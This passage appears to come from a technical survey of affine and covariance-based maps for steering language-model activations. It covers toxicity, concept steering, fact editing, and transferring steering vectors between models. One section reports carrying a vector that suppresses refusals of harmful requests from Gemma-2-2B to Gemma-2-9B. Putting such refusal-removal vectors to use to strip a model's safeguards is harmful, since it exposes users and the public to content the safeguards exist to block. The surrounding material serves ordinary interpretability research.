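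1. Sort the n source values and, separately, the n target values.
2. Treat the values with the same rank as partners, and fit a line by least squares. Its slope is ω = Σ(x₍ᵢ₎ − μ_s)(y₍ᵢ₎ − μ_t) / Σ(x₍ᵢ₎ − μ_s)², where the subscript (i) means the i-th smallest value.
3. Set the constant to μ_t − ωμ_s.

The slopes of all the coordinates form the diagonal of A. Each slope equals σ_t/σ_s, the ratio of the two standard deviations, times the correlation between the sorted lists. When the two distributions have the same shape, this correlation is close to 1, and the result is the Gaussian map for a single coordinate:

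T(x) = μ_t + (σ_t/σ_s)(x − μ_s).

The pairs in step 2 are artificial. Two texts paired in one coordinate will usually be paired with different texts in the next. An R² computed on sorted values would mainly measure how similar the shapes of the two distributions are, so it is not comparable with the R² of a map fitted on real pairs.

Suppose the source values are −1 and 1, and the target values, in the order recorded, are 2.5 and 1.5. The source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Matching the values in the recorded order would give a slope of −0.5. Sorting both sets first gives a slope of 0.5, so T(x) = 2 + 0.5x. The table compares this map with adding δ = 2, and includes a source value farther from the mean.

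| Source value | Push from the map | Result | Push from the mean difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 |

The map places each value as many standard deviations from the target mean as it was from the source mean. Adding the mean difference instead moves the last value to 5, six target standard deviations above the target mean, where the model has probably never operated.

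Raising the strength α also affects the two methods differently in this example. With the map, h' = h + α(T(h) − h) becomes h' = h + α(2 − 0.5h). At α = 2, h' equals 4 for every h, so the coordinate no longer carries any information about the text. With the mean difference, α = 2 adds 4 to every value and preserves the distances between them.

Suppose two coordinates rise together in the source states but vary independently in the target states, and each has the same spread in both sets. Linear-AcT then just adds δ, while the full Gaussian map would also remove the correlation. But Linear-AcT needs only 0.91 megabytes for 52 sites in Gemma2-2B. When α is fixed and the map follows a linear layer, merging the map into that layer's weights avoids any extra computation during generation.

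A line fitted to a few hundred values is least reliable at the extremes. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore apply the map only to values within the range of the source sample when removing a behaviour, but to all values when adding a concept. In a test on toxicity, applying the map to all values raised perplexity on Wikipedia text. The range is computed from averages over each sentence's tokens, which vary less than the values for individual tokens, so the method may skip many values during generation.

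### Fitting the layers in sequence

Linear-AcT steers many layers at once, so maps fitted on unsteered runs can overshoot. Suppose two maps edit the residual stream after layers 10 and 11, and each adds about the same δ. The stream carries the first edit forward, so the states at layer 11 have already moved towards the target when the second map adds δ again. The combined edit could be twice as large as intended.

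Rodríguez and colleagues avoid this by fitting the first map, running the sentences through the model again with that map active, and fitting the second map on the resulting states. They repeat this for each layer, and fit their mean-shift baseline the same way. The procedure takes two runs of the model per layer instead of one run for all layers. It still fits each map to match states at its own layer, whereas joint training can account for all the layers together.

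Fitting the maps in sequence has a small measured benefit. On Gemma2-2B, it reduced the share of toxic continuations from 0.65% to 0.56% for Linear-AcT and from 0.62% to 0.54% for the mean shift. On Llama3-8B, the changes were 0.03 and 0.02 percentage points. All four differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The maps in the Gemma comparison act on the normalised outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts before these join the residual stream, which may make double pushes less of a problem.

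### Toxicity

Singh and colleagues tested both of their maps on GPT-2 large. They fitted them on the final hidden state of each comment in a balanced set of toxic and non-toxic comments. At each generation step, they edited the model's last hidden state only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. They generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. In an additional test, they edited every state.

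| Steering of GPT-2 large | Average of each prompt's highest toxicity score | Share toxic | Perplexity of continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean difference, selected states | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Covariance map, selected states | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean difference, all states | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
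| Covariance map, all states | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

With the same selection rule, the covariance map reduced toxicity more than the mean difference did, but it also made the text less fluent. Applying the mean difference to every state gave almost the same result as applying the covariance map to selected states. It did slightly less damage on Wikipedia text and produced slightly less fluent continuations. Part of the map's apparent advantage may therefore come from intervening more strongly. Singh and colleagues did not vary α, so they did not compare the two methods at equal fluency.

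The last row shows how a map can damage unrelated text. The correction (A − I)(h − μ_s) grows with a state's distance from the toxic mean, and states from an encyclopaedia article may be far from it.

This experiment also provides little evidence about steering in the middle of a model. No layer follows the last hidden state, so adding δ there mostly raises or lowers the score of each possible next token by a fixed amount. Singh and colleagues suggest another limitation, which is that they fitted the maps on the ends of complete comments but applied them after every token. Several methods that need extra training or gradient computations reduced the share of toxic text further, to as low as 0.02.

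On newer models, Rodríguez and colleagues found no benefit from adjusting the spread. They used 1,000 prompts likely to lead to toxic text and repeated the experiment five times.

| Steering | Gemma2-2B, toxic continuations | Gemma2-2B, perplexity on Wikipedia text | Llama3-8B, toxic continuations | Llama3-8B, perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17% | 13.98 | 5.80% | 9.06 |
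| Mean difference | 0.54% | 14.21 | 1.38% | 9.56 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 14.79 | 1.35% | 9.56 |

Toxic and non-toxic sentences do differ in spread in Gemma2-2B, but the differences apparently matter little for whether the text is toxic. On a second toxicity measure, which used a language model as the judge, Linear-AcT and the mean difference scored almost equally on Gemma, and the mean difference did better on Llama (5.60% against 6.68%). But Linear-AcT preserved more variety between continuations. A score for repeated phrasing across texts was 0.130 without steering, 0.134 with Linear-AcT and 0.140 with the mean difference.

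### Concepts and truthful answers

Rodríguez and colleagues also steered Gemma2-2B towards seven concepts, including football, clouds and flowers. For each concept, they collected 700 sentences that contained it and 700 that did not. They generated 500 sentences at each strength α and used another model to judge whether the concept was present. With Linear-AcT, the concept appeared most often at about α = 1, in a median of 87% of sentences. At higher strengths, the concept became rarer and the text got worse, as one might expect if large values of α distort the spread. The mean difference worked best at about α = 2.5.

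The researchers regard the peak at α = 1 as an important practical advantage, because a user does not have to search for a good strength. This does not mean that the map gives better text than a fixed vector at its own best strength. A vector derived from a linear classifier, for example, reached similar concept presence and perplexity at about α = 5.

The map was slightly better than the mean difference at making models choose true answers on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, but most of the improvement comes from the shift in the mean. Accuracy on Gemma2-2B rose from 21.1% to 25.1% with the mean difference and to 26.0% with Linear-AcT. On Llama3-8B it rose from 25.5% to 32.9% and 33.2%, respectively. Linear-AcT's extra gain exceeds the variation between five runs on Gemma but not on Llama.

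### Editing facts

The covariance part made a much larger difference when *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) used the full Gaussian map to change individual facts. For each fact, a language model writes about 100 paraphrases of a prompt that the old answer would complete. The source set consists of the last hidden states at the ends of these prompts, some of which follow an instruction to repeat the old answer. The target set comes from the same paraphrases, each preceded by an instruction that makes the model give the new answer. *SAKE* applies the map only when a new prompt lies close enough to the centre of the training prompts.

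They compared the map with adding δ at α = 1, using the same rule for when to intervene in both cases. The first two rows of the table cover 2,000 edits from Counterfact, a collection of false facts for testing such methods. The other rows cover 885 edits of facts about well-known subjects and test whether the model uses the new fact to answer related questions.

| Correct answers | GPT2-XL, mean difference | GPT2-XL, map | Llama-2-7B, mean difference | Llama-2-7B, map |
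|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 85.1% | 97.0% | 91.1% | 97.7% |
| Paraphrased question | 35.5% | 84.9% | 40.7% | 82.0% |
| Two-step question about the same subject | 47.9% | 50.0% | 20.8% | 44.3% |
| Two-step question that describes the subject indirectly | 32.1% | 33.3% | 20.6% | 27.6% |
| Question using another name for the subject | 52.7% | 54.6% | 50.2% | 53.3% |

The gain of more than 40 points on paraphrases is the largest advantage over translation in any of these experiments. Scialanga and colleagues attribute it to preserving the target distribution. But every target state in this task leads to the same answer, so the target states may vary much less than the source states. If so, the map shrinks the differences between the paraphrases' states and moves them all towards μ_t. Replacing every state with μ_t might then do nearly as well on these questions. Testing this would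 show whether the details of the covariance matter or only the shrinking.

The smaller gains on related questions fit this explanation for GPT2-XL, since those questions have different answers and shrinking should help less. But on Llama-2-7B, the map more than doubled the score for two-step questions about the same subject. The researchers fitted the Llama maps on about 50 such related prompts per edit. For GPT2-XL, they used 10 and added noisy copies of those prompts' hidden states, so the covariance estimates may have been poorer.

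Scialanga and colleagues report the mean difference only at α = 1, well below its best strength in the concept experiments on Gemma, so testing other strengths could change the size of the advantage. They also had natural pairs, because the same paraphrase appears with and without the instruction. The Gaussian map ignores this pairing. A regression on the pairs might work better or worse, so including it could also change the size of the advantage. The experiment does not compare the two methods' side effects on unrelated prompts, because both use the same rule to decide when to intervene.

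### Replacing one concept with another

The maps above minimise the movement of source states only, so nothing in the fit protects other text. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, minimise the average movement over general text instead. Their requirement is that the steered states should vary with the presence of the source concept as the original states vary with the presence of the target concept. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of states from general text, and let s = μ_s − μ. If the two concepts are equally common in the data, the solution simplifies to

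T(x) = x + [sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)] δ.

The fraction in brackets is a single number that estimates how strongly the source concept is present. It equals 1 at the source mean, which moves by exactly δ, and 0 at the mean of general text, which does not move. So MidSteer is a rank-one map that adds the mean difference with a strength that depends on the state. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which ordinary text varies a lot, so the estimate is less sensitive to features unrelated to the concept. The researchers estimate Σ from 50,000 samples and each concept's relation to the states from 1,000.

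One experiment tested whether steering the attention output in every layer of Llama-2-7B-chat could replace toxicity with helpfulness. Automatic classifiers scored toxicity on prompts likely to produce it and helpfulness on prompts written to test it. A judge model rated from 0 to 10 how well steering preserved four unrelated concepts, including sarcasm and mathematics. The scores below are for the strongest setting in the main results.

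| Steering of Llama-2-7B-chat | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 |
| Rescaling along δ | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity by about a quarter without worsening the other scores. It was meant to replace toxicity with helpfulness, but helpfulness did not rise.

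The results do not include a test against adding the mean difference, δ. The second row's method subtracts a multiple of the state's component along δ. Subtracting twice the component reflects the state, which swaps the source and target concepts. When Gaintseva and colleagues used the method on Qwen2.5-14B to replace horses with motorcycles, a request for a story about a motorcycle produced one about a stallion. Adding δ should not fail in this way, because it would push a motorcycle state further toward motorcycles.

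The table gives some evidence that covariance helps. LEACE-Switch also reflects the states, but it accounts for the covariance of general text, and it is identical to the simpler reflection when that covariance is the identity matrix and the mean is zero. At the same nominal strength, LEACE-Switch preserved unrelated concepts almost perfectly, while the simpler reflection severely damaged them. LEACE-Switch uses covariance to help the map detect the source concept and leave other text alone, whereas *Representation Surgery* and *SAKE* use it to match the spread of the source states to that of the targets.

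## Carrying steering directions from one model to another

The regression that connects two sets of states in one model can also connect two models, so that a steering vector found in one can steer the other. Researchers would like to find vectors in a small model, where experiments take less compute, and reuse them in a large one. They apply the map to the vector once, before generation, and then add the result as a fixed vector. The obvious comparison is with the native vector, which is the mean difference computed from the target model's own states.

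### Fitting a map between models

Here, x is the source model's state at a token, and y is the target model's state at the same token. Fitting the map takes three steps.

1. Run the same general text through both models and store the states. Models from one family usually share a tokenizer, so their tokens match one to one. With different tokenizers, experimenters can pair only the last token of each text, or only words that are a single token in both models.
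2. Choose a layer in each model.
3. Regress the target states on the source states to get T(x) = Ax + b.

Papers differ in how they match layers between models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) chose a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the layer of the larger model whose states correlated best with its own. They paired layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B, both a little over three quarters of the way up. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used layers about 70% of the way up in every Qwen3 model. On Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, layers 22 to 30 worked about equally well, but the effect at layer 18 was too weak. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) also recommend similar relative depths, but their training settings list layer 20 for both Gemma models,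 which is 77% of the way up the smaller one and only 48% of the way up the larger.

The two models' states usually differ in size, so A is rectangular. From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, it has 3,584 rows and 2,304 columns. The push can no longer be split into δ and a correction, because T(x) − x is undefined when x and T(x) belong to different spaces. For the same reason, a ridge penalty cannot shrink A towards the identity. A map from a narrow model to a wide one also reaches only part of the wide model's space (here at most 2,304 of 3,584 dimensions), so it misses any part of the native vector outside that subspace.

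### Rules for directions and probes

A steering vector is a difference between states. If v = x′ − x, then

T(x′) − T(x) = (Ax′ + b) − (Ax + b) = Av.

When a steering vector is the difference between two hidden states, the affine map's constant term cancels, so multiplying the vector by the map's matrix is enough to convert it for the other model. The same holds for a difference between mean states, because an affine map sends the mean of a set of states to the mean of the mapped states.

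How close Av comes to the native vector depends on the map's errors. Write each target state as y = Ax + b + e, where e is the error, and average separately over texts with the behaviour and texts without it. Then

native vector = Av + (mean error with the behaviour − mean error without it).

Errors unrelated to the behaviour cancel in this difference, so a map can carry a direction well even if it predicts individual states poorly. This matters for the ridge maps in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, which left about a third of the variance unexplained. Conversely, a map with a high R² can carry a direction badly if its small errors all point the same way when the behaviour is present.

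A probe needs a different rule because it turns a state into a score. Suppose a probe scores source states as p·x + c. To score a target state y, one first maps it back to the source model with a reverse map S(y) = Cy + k, fitted from target states to source states. The score becomes

p·(Cy + k) + c = (Cᵀp)·y + (p·k + c).

So the transpose of the reverse map carries the probe's direction, and the constant k shifts its threshold.

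For example, suppose the target states have the same two coordinates as the source states, except that the first is twice as large. The steering vector (1, 1) then becomes (2, 1). A probe that adds the two source coordinates must halve the first target coordinate before adding, so its direction becomes (0.5, 1). Using (2, 1) as the probe would give the first source coordinate four times the weight of the second. If the map A is a pure rotation, the reverse map is Aᵀ, and the transpose of Aᵀ is A, so steering vectors and probe directions transform the same way.

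Chen and colleagues use both rules. They train the forward and reverse maps together, with a penalty that pushes each to undo the other. A regression can change the vector's length, so Chen's group and Vitenko both rescale the carried vector to length one and set the steering strength in the target model.

Bello and colleagues' formula for carrying a steering vector includes the constant. In the notation used here, it is Av + b, which treats the vector as if it were a state. The constant is the same for every behaviour, so a large b would make all carried vectors point in nearly the same direction. If b had length 10, and two behaviours' vectors Av had length 1 and were perpendicular to b and to each other, the cosine similarity of the two sums would be 0.99. Opposite behaviours would also no longer have opposite vectors, since mapping −v gives −Av + b. The carried vectors still had effects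 specific to their behaviours, which suggests that the constant did little damage. Either b was small compared with Av or the experiments left it out.

### Between two sizes of Gemma

Bello and colleagues propose that an affine map should connect any two models that share a tokenizer and training data. They argue that each model's states combine the same underlying features, projected into its own space. They fitted maps from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens of general text. For the chat versions, they used a mixture that was one third conversations.

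One test used the vector that stops chat models from refusing harmful requests, computed as the difference between mean hidden states on 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts. GPT-4.1 judged whether the steered answers were harmless. Vectors carried from the small model to the large one, and from the large to the small, reduced refusals about as well as the target model's own vector. The result is encouraging but imprecise because each data point averages only 15 answers.

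The other test covered 13 multiple-choice datasets on topics such as narcissism and corrigibility. For each question, the researchers measured how strongly the larger model preferred one answer, first with the native vector and then with the carried one. The mean correlation between the two sets of preferences ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across datasets. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model answers the same questions both times, so its preferences would correlate to some extent even if neither vector did anything. The squared differences between the preferences were small, but they would also be small if both vectors had little effect. A comparison with an unsteered model or a random vector would separate the effect of the carried vector from this background agreement.

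Chen and colleagues measured generated text. They made the same two Gemma models answer English prompts in 20 other European languages. For each language, they took the mean difference between its states and English states in parallel sentences and rescaled it to a unit vector v. They then set the state's component along v to z, its average value in the target language:

h' = h + (z − v·h)v.

This is a rank-one map, with A − I = −vvᵀ and b = zv, rather than a fixed addition. When they carried a vector to another model, they recomputed z in that model, so the intervention still used some of the receiving model's own states. The table gives the share of 163 prompts answered in the intended language, which was at most 1% without steering.

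| Language | 2B, native | 2B, carried from 9B | 9B, native | 9B, carried from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Mean of all 20 | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

The carried vectors nearly match the native ones in German and fail completely in Czech. The averages for the larger model are misleadingly favorable to the carried vectors, because in French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese the native vectors hardly worked (7% to 9%) while the carried ones reached 53% to 69%. In the other 16 languages, the carried vectors average 13% and the native ones 37%. The failure of the native French vector is odd, since the same procedure works well in the smaller model. It also shows that a native vector's performance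 isn't always a reliable upper limit for a carried one.

Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages, and found that vectors for a language transferred better the more often that language appeared in it. A regression is unlikely to learn how two models represent Czech from text that contains hardly any Czech. Adding Czech text to the fitting data might therefore improve the transfer of Czech vectors more than a better average fit on English would, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

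They also used the map to transfer whole states. The first layers of one model processed the text, the map converted the states, and the last layers of the other model predicted the next token. Going from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B gave a loss of 3.28 (lower is better), compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two models on their own. The combined model therefore predicted text worse than either original, even though the same map transfers the German vector almost perfectly. Results were better from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, with a loss of 3.08, close to the smaller model's 3.07 but above the larger model's 2.77.

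Probes transferred more easily in their experiments. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on the hidden states of Pythia-70M classified text from Pythia-160M about as accurately as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Probing a pair of small models is an easier test than steering a pair of larger ones, but Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report a similar tendency when probing and steering are compared on the same model pairs.

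According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) had mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder to carry interventions between models. Oozeer's group also fitted its maps on the same data it used to derive the steering vectors, whereas the Gemma studies used general text. Fitting a map on the data used to derive a steering vector should reduce the errors that matter for the steered behaviour. But this requires the target model's states on those texts, which are enough to compute a mean difference directly in the target model. Carrying a vector over then saves little work, unless the source vector was harder to find than a mean difference.

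### Shorter reasoning in larger Qwen3 models

Vitenko transferred a vector of this kind, which takes more work to produce. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and often stop to check it with a phrase such as "Wait". Vitenko trained two helper models for Qwen3-1.7B. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other rebuilds a state from a description. At 35 points in one solution where the model was about to start a check, Vitenko edited the description, replacing the predicted check with a continuation of the solution. The second helper rebuilt a state from each version of the description. Vitenko then scaled each of the 35 differences to length one and averaged them to get a direction called N. Adding N at paragraph breaks shortens the model's reasoning.

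Ridge maps then carried N, without the constant, to three larger models. The table compares token savings on 400 mathematics problems for the two models that also had a native vector, which is the mean state before ordinary paragraphs minus the mean state before "Wait" paragraphs.

| Direction added | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| N, carried from 1.7B | 31.9% | 30.2% |
| Mean difference, native | 26.7% | 25.9% |
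| Mean difference, carried from 1.7B | 22.0% | not tested on these problems |
| Random direction, carried from 1.7B | −6.6% | −7.2% |

N saves more than the native vector, but the two differ in both how the direction was built and where it came from. Comparing the two mean differences on Qwen3-8B isolates the effect of carrying a direction between models. The carried one keeps 82% of the native saving. On a set of 128 harder competition problems, the two are almost equal, with savings of 8.7% and 8.8% and accuracy losses of 2.7 and 2.4 percentage points.

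On the 235-billion-parameter model, N saved 35.1% of tokens. Savings were similar across model sizes partly because Vitenko tuned the strength for each larger model to match the 1.7B model's saving on development problems as closely as possible. Accuracy on the 400 problems fell by less than one percentage point in all three larger models, but they solve about 98% or more of these problems without steering, so a difference between careful and careless reasoning would be hard to detect. On the competition problems, accuracy fell by 3.2 to 5.6 points.

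The same maps preserved whole states much less well. Vitenko mapped states from the larger models to the 1.7B model, put them through the description and reconstruction steps, and then used the other map to bring them back. The score is similar to R², except that it first scales every state to length one.

| States rebuilt | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| 1.7B, through the description only | 0.632 |
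| 8B, through both maps only | 0.584 |
| 8B, through both maps and the description | 0.334 |
| 30B, through both maps only | 0.686 |
| 30B, through both maps and the description | 0.386 |

For the 8B model, the maps alone leave 42% of the variance unexplained, and the description adds another 25 points. At least for that model, the loss is split more evenly than Vitenko suggests in attributing most of it to the description. Part of the loss is unavoidable because every state passes through a model with only 2,048 dimensions. Steering with N uses neither the description nor the reverse map. It only requires the forward map to be accurate along one direction, which a score averaged over whole states does not measure.

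### Rotation or regression

Instead of a ridge map, one can fit a Procrustes map, as in *StateBridge*, to rule out stretching. When both models have the same number of dimensions, this is the matrix R that minimises

Σ‖R(xᵢ − μ_s) − (yᵢ − μ_t)‖², subject to RᵀR = I.

R preserves lengths, so when the squared error is expanded, the only term that depends on R is −2 tr(RᵀYᵀX), where X and Y hold the centred states as before. The R that minimises the error is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YᵀX. This R keeps the directions in which the two models' states vary together but replaces the singular values in Σ with 1. If the models differ in width, R acts as a rotation on a shared subspace and discards the rest.

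Ridge regression uses the same matrix, YᵀX. As the penalty λ grows, the ridge map A approaches YᵀX/λ, which equals UΣVᵀ/λ. Rescaling the carried vector removes the factor 1/λ but not Σ, so a heavily penalised ridge map gives the most weight to the directions in which the two models vary together most, while a Procrustes map weights all matched directions equally.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, derive when a rotation is enough. They represent each word at a given layer by a vector, the direction that most increases the model's tendency to write that word at the current position or later, averaged over many texts. They show that a rotation, with one overall change of scale, maps one model's centred word vectors exactly onto another's if and only if the inner products among the first model's centred vectors match those among the second's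 up to a constant factor. In terms of steering, pushing towards "dog" must then raise "puppy" and "carburetor" in the same proportions in both models.

Training does not guarantee this agreement, because networks trained to predict the next token may differ by any invertible linear map. Normalisation inside transformers narrows the possibilities for a single model, since most current models rescale each state to a fixed length before passing it to a layer. With this rescaling, a linear change to the later weights could compensate for a rotation of the state space but not for a stretch. The angles between a model's word vectors are therefore a property of the model and not of an arbitrary coordinate system. Whether two models have the same angles has to be measured.

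Murphy and Brostow tested this transfer on 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. They fitted each map on 6,000 words, used it to carry the vectors of 300 other words into the target model, and compared each transferred vector's effects with those of the target model's own vector for the same word. The scores below are rank correlations between the two vectors' side effects on the probabilities of 2,499 other words.

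| Map fitted on word vectors | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation with rescaling | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The version with rescaling evens out the spread of the source vectors, rotates them, and gives them the spread of the target vectors. It has the form Σ_t^(1/2) Q Σ_s^(−1/2), like the covariance-matching maps for unpaired states, but the pairs determine the rotation Q. It closes most of the gap to ridge, so ridge's advantage over the version without rescaling comes mainly from accounting for differences in spread along each model's axes.

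The rotation promotes the intended word at least as well as ridge does. In the middle layers, it made the word the model's top prediction in 95.5% of cases, against 91.7% for ridge and 98.2% for the target model's own vector. In late layers, the vectors carried by rotation and by ridge both raised the word's log-probability by 17.6, slightly more than the 17.3 from the target model's own vector. These results are strong across model families, but they come from vectors for single words, so they do not show how well a rotation would carry the mean difference for a broad behaviour such as refusal.

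Using these maps to carry a mean difference can also conflict with the transfer rules. A word vector is the gradient of a score, so it transforms like a probe. A ridge map fitted on word vectors is therefore suited to carrying word vectors, but not differences between hidden states. A rotation fitted on word vectors can carry both, to the extent that the two models differ by a rotation.

Murphy and Brostow also fitted maps on hidden states, using each word's average state at the end of text snippets. Between language models, these maps scored 0.81 with a rotation and 0.89 with ridge, so fitting on output-linked vectors gave no clear advantage. It helped more when they carried vectors from language models into the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. A rotation fitted on word vectors made the model name a different object in 80% of tests, compared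 with 41% for a rotation fitted on hidden states. Much of that gap came from cluttered photographs. When they used clean crops of single objects for the hidden states, and fewer words for both maps, the gap narrowed to 58% versus 47%.

Ridge is the better default for carrying a mean difference when there are many pairs of hidden states, because the two models may stretch their axes differently, which a rotation cannot correct. A rotation suits cases where one map must serve both probes and steering vectors, or where there are too few pairs to estimate the stretching reliably. Neither helps much if the models share little linear structure. Between language models and image classifiers trained without text, rotated word vectors had 20% to 23% of the native vectors' effect, and those mapped with ridge had 23% to 27%.

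## Applying a map during generation and measuring its effect

To steer with a fitted map, an experimenter must decide which hidden states to change and by how much. These decisions can affect the generated text as much as the choice between a map and a vector, so a fair comparison requires keeping them the same for every method or tuning them equally for each.

### Layer and token positions

The best layer depends on the behaviour as well as the model. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, from English to Chinese. Early layers were resistant to steering, layer 12 was a bottleneck, and layers 17 to 23 worked well. Steering at the last layer made almost all the output Chinese, but the output often collapsed into repetition. For English to Spanish, layers 5 to 7 worked as well as layers 17 to 21.

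The choice of token positions matters because the effects of an edit persist in the KV cache. Each attention layer computes keys and values from a token's hidden state and stores them there for later tokens to read. An edit made during prompt processing therefore still influences the answer after the hook is switched off. Srivastav tested steering on the prompt only, on the generated tokens only, and on both. Sadeghi and Becker steer from the last prompt token onward.

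The positions used for fitting may differ from those used for steering. *LocUS* (2026) computes a vector by averaging states over the prompt, but applies it only at the last token of the text so far. Such a mismatch changes the average shift a map adds to the hidden states, but not the shift from a fixed vector, which is the same at every position.

Steering at every step can cause a similar shift, because later tokens depend on text and states that the map has already changed. If the incoming states come to average μ_t, adding the mean difference still shifts them by δ, while the map's average push becomes Aδ. Once the behaviour is present, the map therefore pushes less if it shrinks deviations and more if it stretches them.

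### Strength, replacement and length

*Iterative Matrix Steering* replaces each state with T(h), so α = 1. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes COAST, which blends the old and new states by multiplying the old state by (1 − α)I + αC, where C is a matrix fitted on successful and failed runs. Blending lets the experimenter try a weak version of a map first. Setting α above 1 extrapolates past the mapped state, and a high enough α reverses the sign of the deviations that A shrinks.

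Steering strengths for unit-length vectors are hard to compare across models because hidden states differ in scale. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the average variance of a coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore multiply the steering vector by the length of the current hidden state. Srivastav reports the relative size of each edit, ‖h' − h‖/‖h‖, which also works for maps.

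Some methods restore the state's original length after the edit:

h'' = h' · ‖h‖/‖h'‖.

When the map makes a large change to a hidden state, the state's norm grows, so the outputs that later layers add become relatively small. Rescaling the state to its original norm prevents this, but it can also undo part of the map. For example, if T maps (3, 4) to (6, 8), rescaling returns exactly (3, 4). Rescaling also makes the intervention nonlinear, and the mean of the mapped states generally no longer matches the target mean, so a rescaled map should count as a separate method.

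### What to measure

The measure that takes the least compute is the answer margin, the log-probability of the desired answer minus that of an alternative. It can detect changes too small to alter any answer. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy and tested it on 1,024 new factual claims. The margin rose by 0.37, but accuracy did not reliably improve.

Rating free text instead of scoring answer choices can reverse the ranking of two models by how much steering helps them. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. When they scored complete answer choices, steering helped Qwen when the user was wrong without harming it when the user was right, but it made DeepSeek-V2-Lite worse when the user was right. When three people rated free answers, steering made DeepSeek state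 the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, with no clear loss when the user was right, while Qwen improved by less than two points. An automatic judge agreed too poorly with the raters to replace them, with an F1 score of 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement) against the 0.80 the researchers had required.

To assess fluency, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model and compares this with the same measure for the unsteered model's own answers. Repetitive text can score well on this test because each repeat is easy to predict, so Srivastav also counts repeated phrases.

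Which steering method looks better can depend on whether accuracy on an unrelated test is also measured. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that Activation Addition, which adds a fixed vector, raised the share of truthful answers from Gemma-2-2B from 51% to 68%, while Linear-AcT reached only 53%. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, fell from 52% to 35% with Activation Addition and was 55% with Linear-AcT. These results do not show which method would give more truthful answers at the same MMLU accuracy. A single unrelated test may also miss side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found widespread side effects. Steering one behaviour could strengthen a second even where steering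 the second weakened the first.

Average accuracy also hides the errors that steering introduces, since it stays the same if steering corrects 20 answers and spoils 20 others. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) counts improved and worsened problems separately and generates new text for every condition. Luo's paired prompts also separate gains from losses. In three of the four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score when the user was wrong and lowered it when the user was right, so the vector may have made the model contradict users in general.

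### Controls

Each control keeps some properties of the full map and removes others.

| Condition | Kept from the full map | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Prompts and sampling settings | The model would have written this anyway |
| δ alone | Layer, positions, shift of the mean | The correction contributes nothing |
| Map fitted on shuffled pairs | δ and the spread of each set | Pulling states towards μ_t is enough |
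| Random vector | Length of the push | Any push of this size would work |
| δ plus a random low-rank correction | δ, rank, average size of the correction | Any correction of this rank would work |
| True target state | Layer and positions | A failed map merely predicted the targets badly |

Shuffling the partners removes only the relation between individual sources and targets. With many pairs and a penalty on A − I, the shuffled fit approaches

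T(x) = μ_t + [λ/(s² + λ)](x − μ_s)

along a source component whose squared deviations sum to s². So the control map still pulls states towards the target mean, most strongly along directions in which the source states vary a lot. If it steers as well as the real map, the pairing did not matter.

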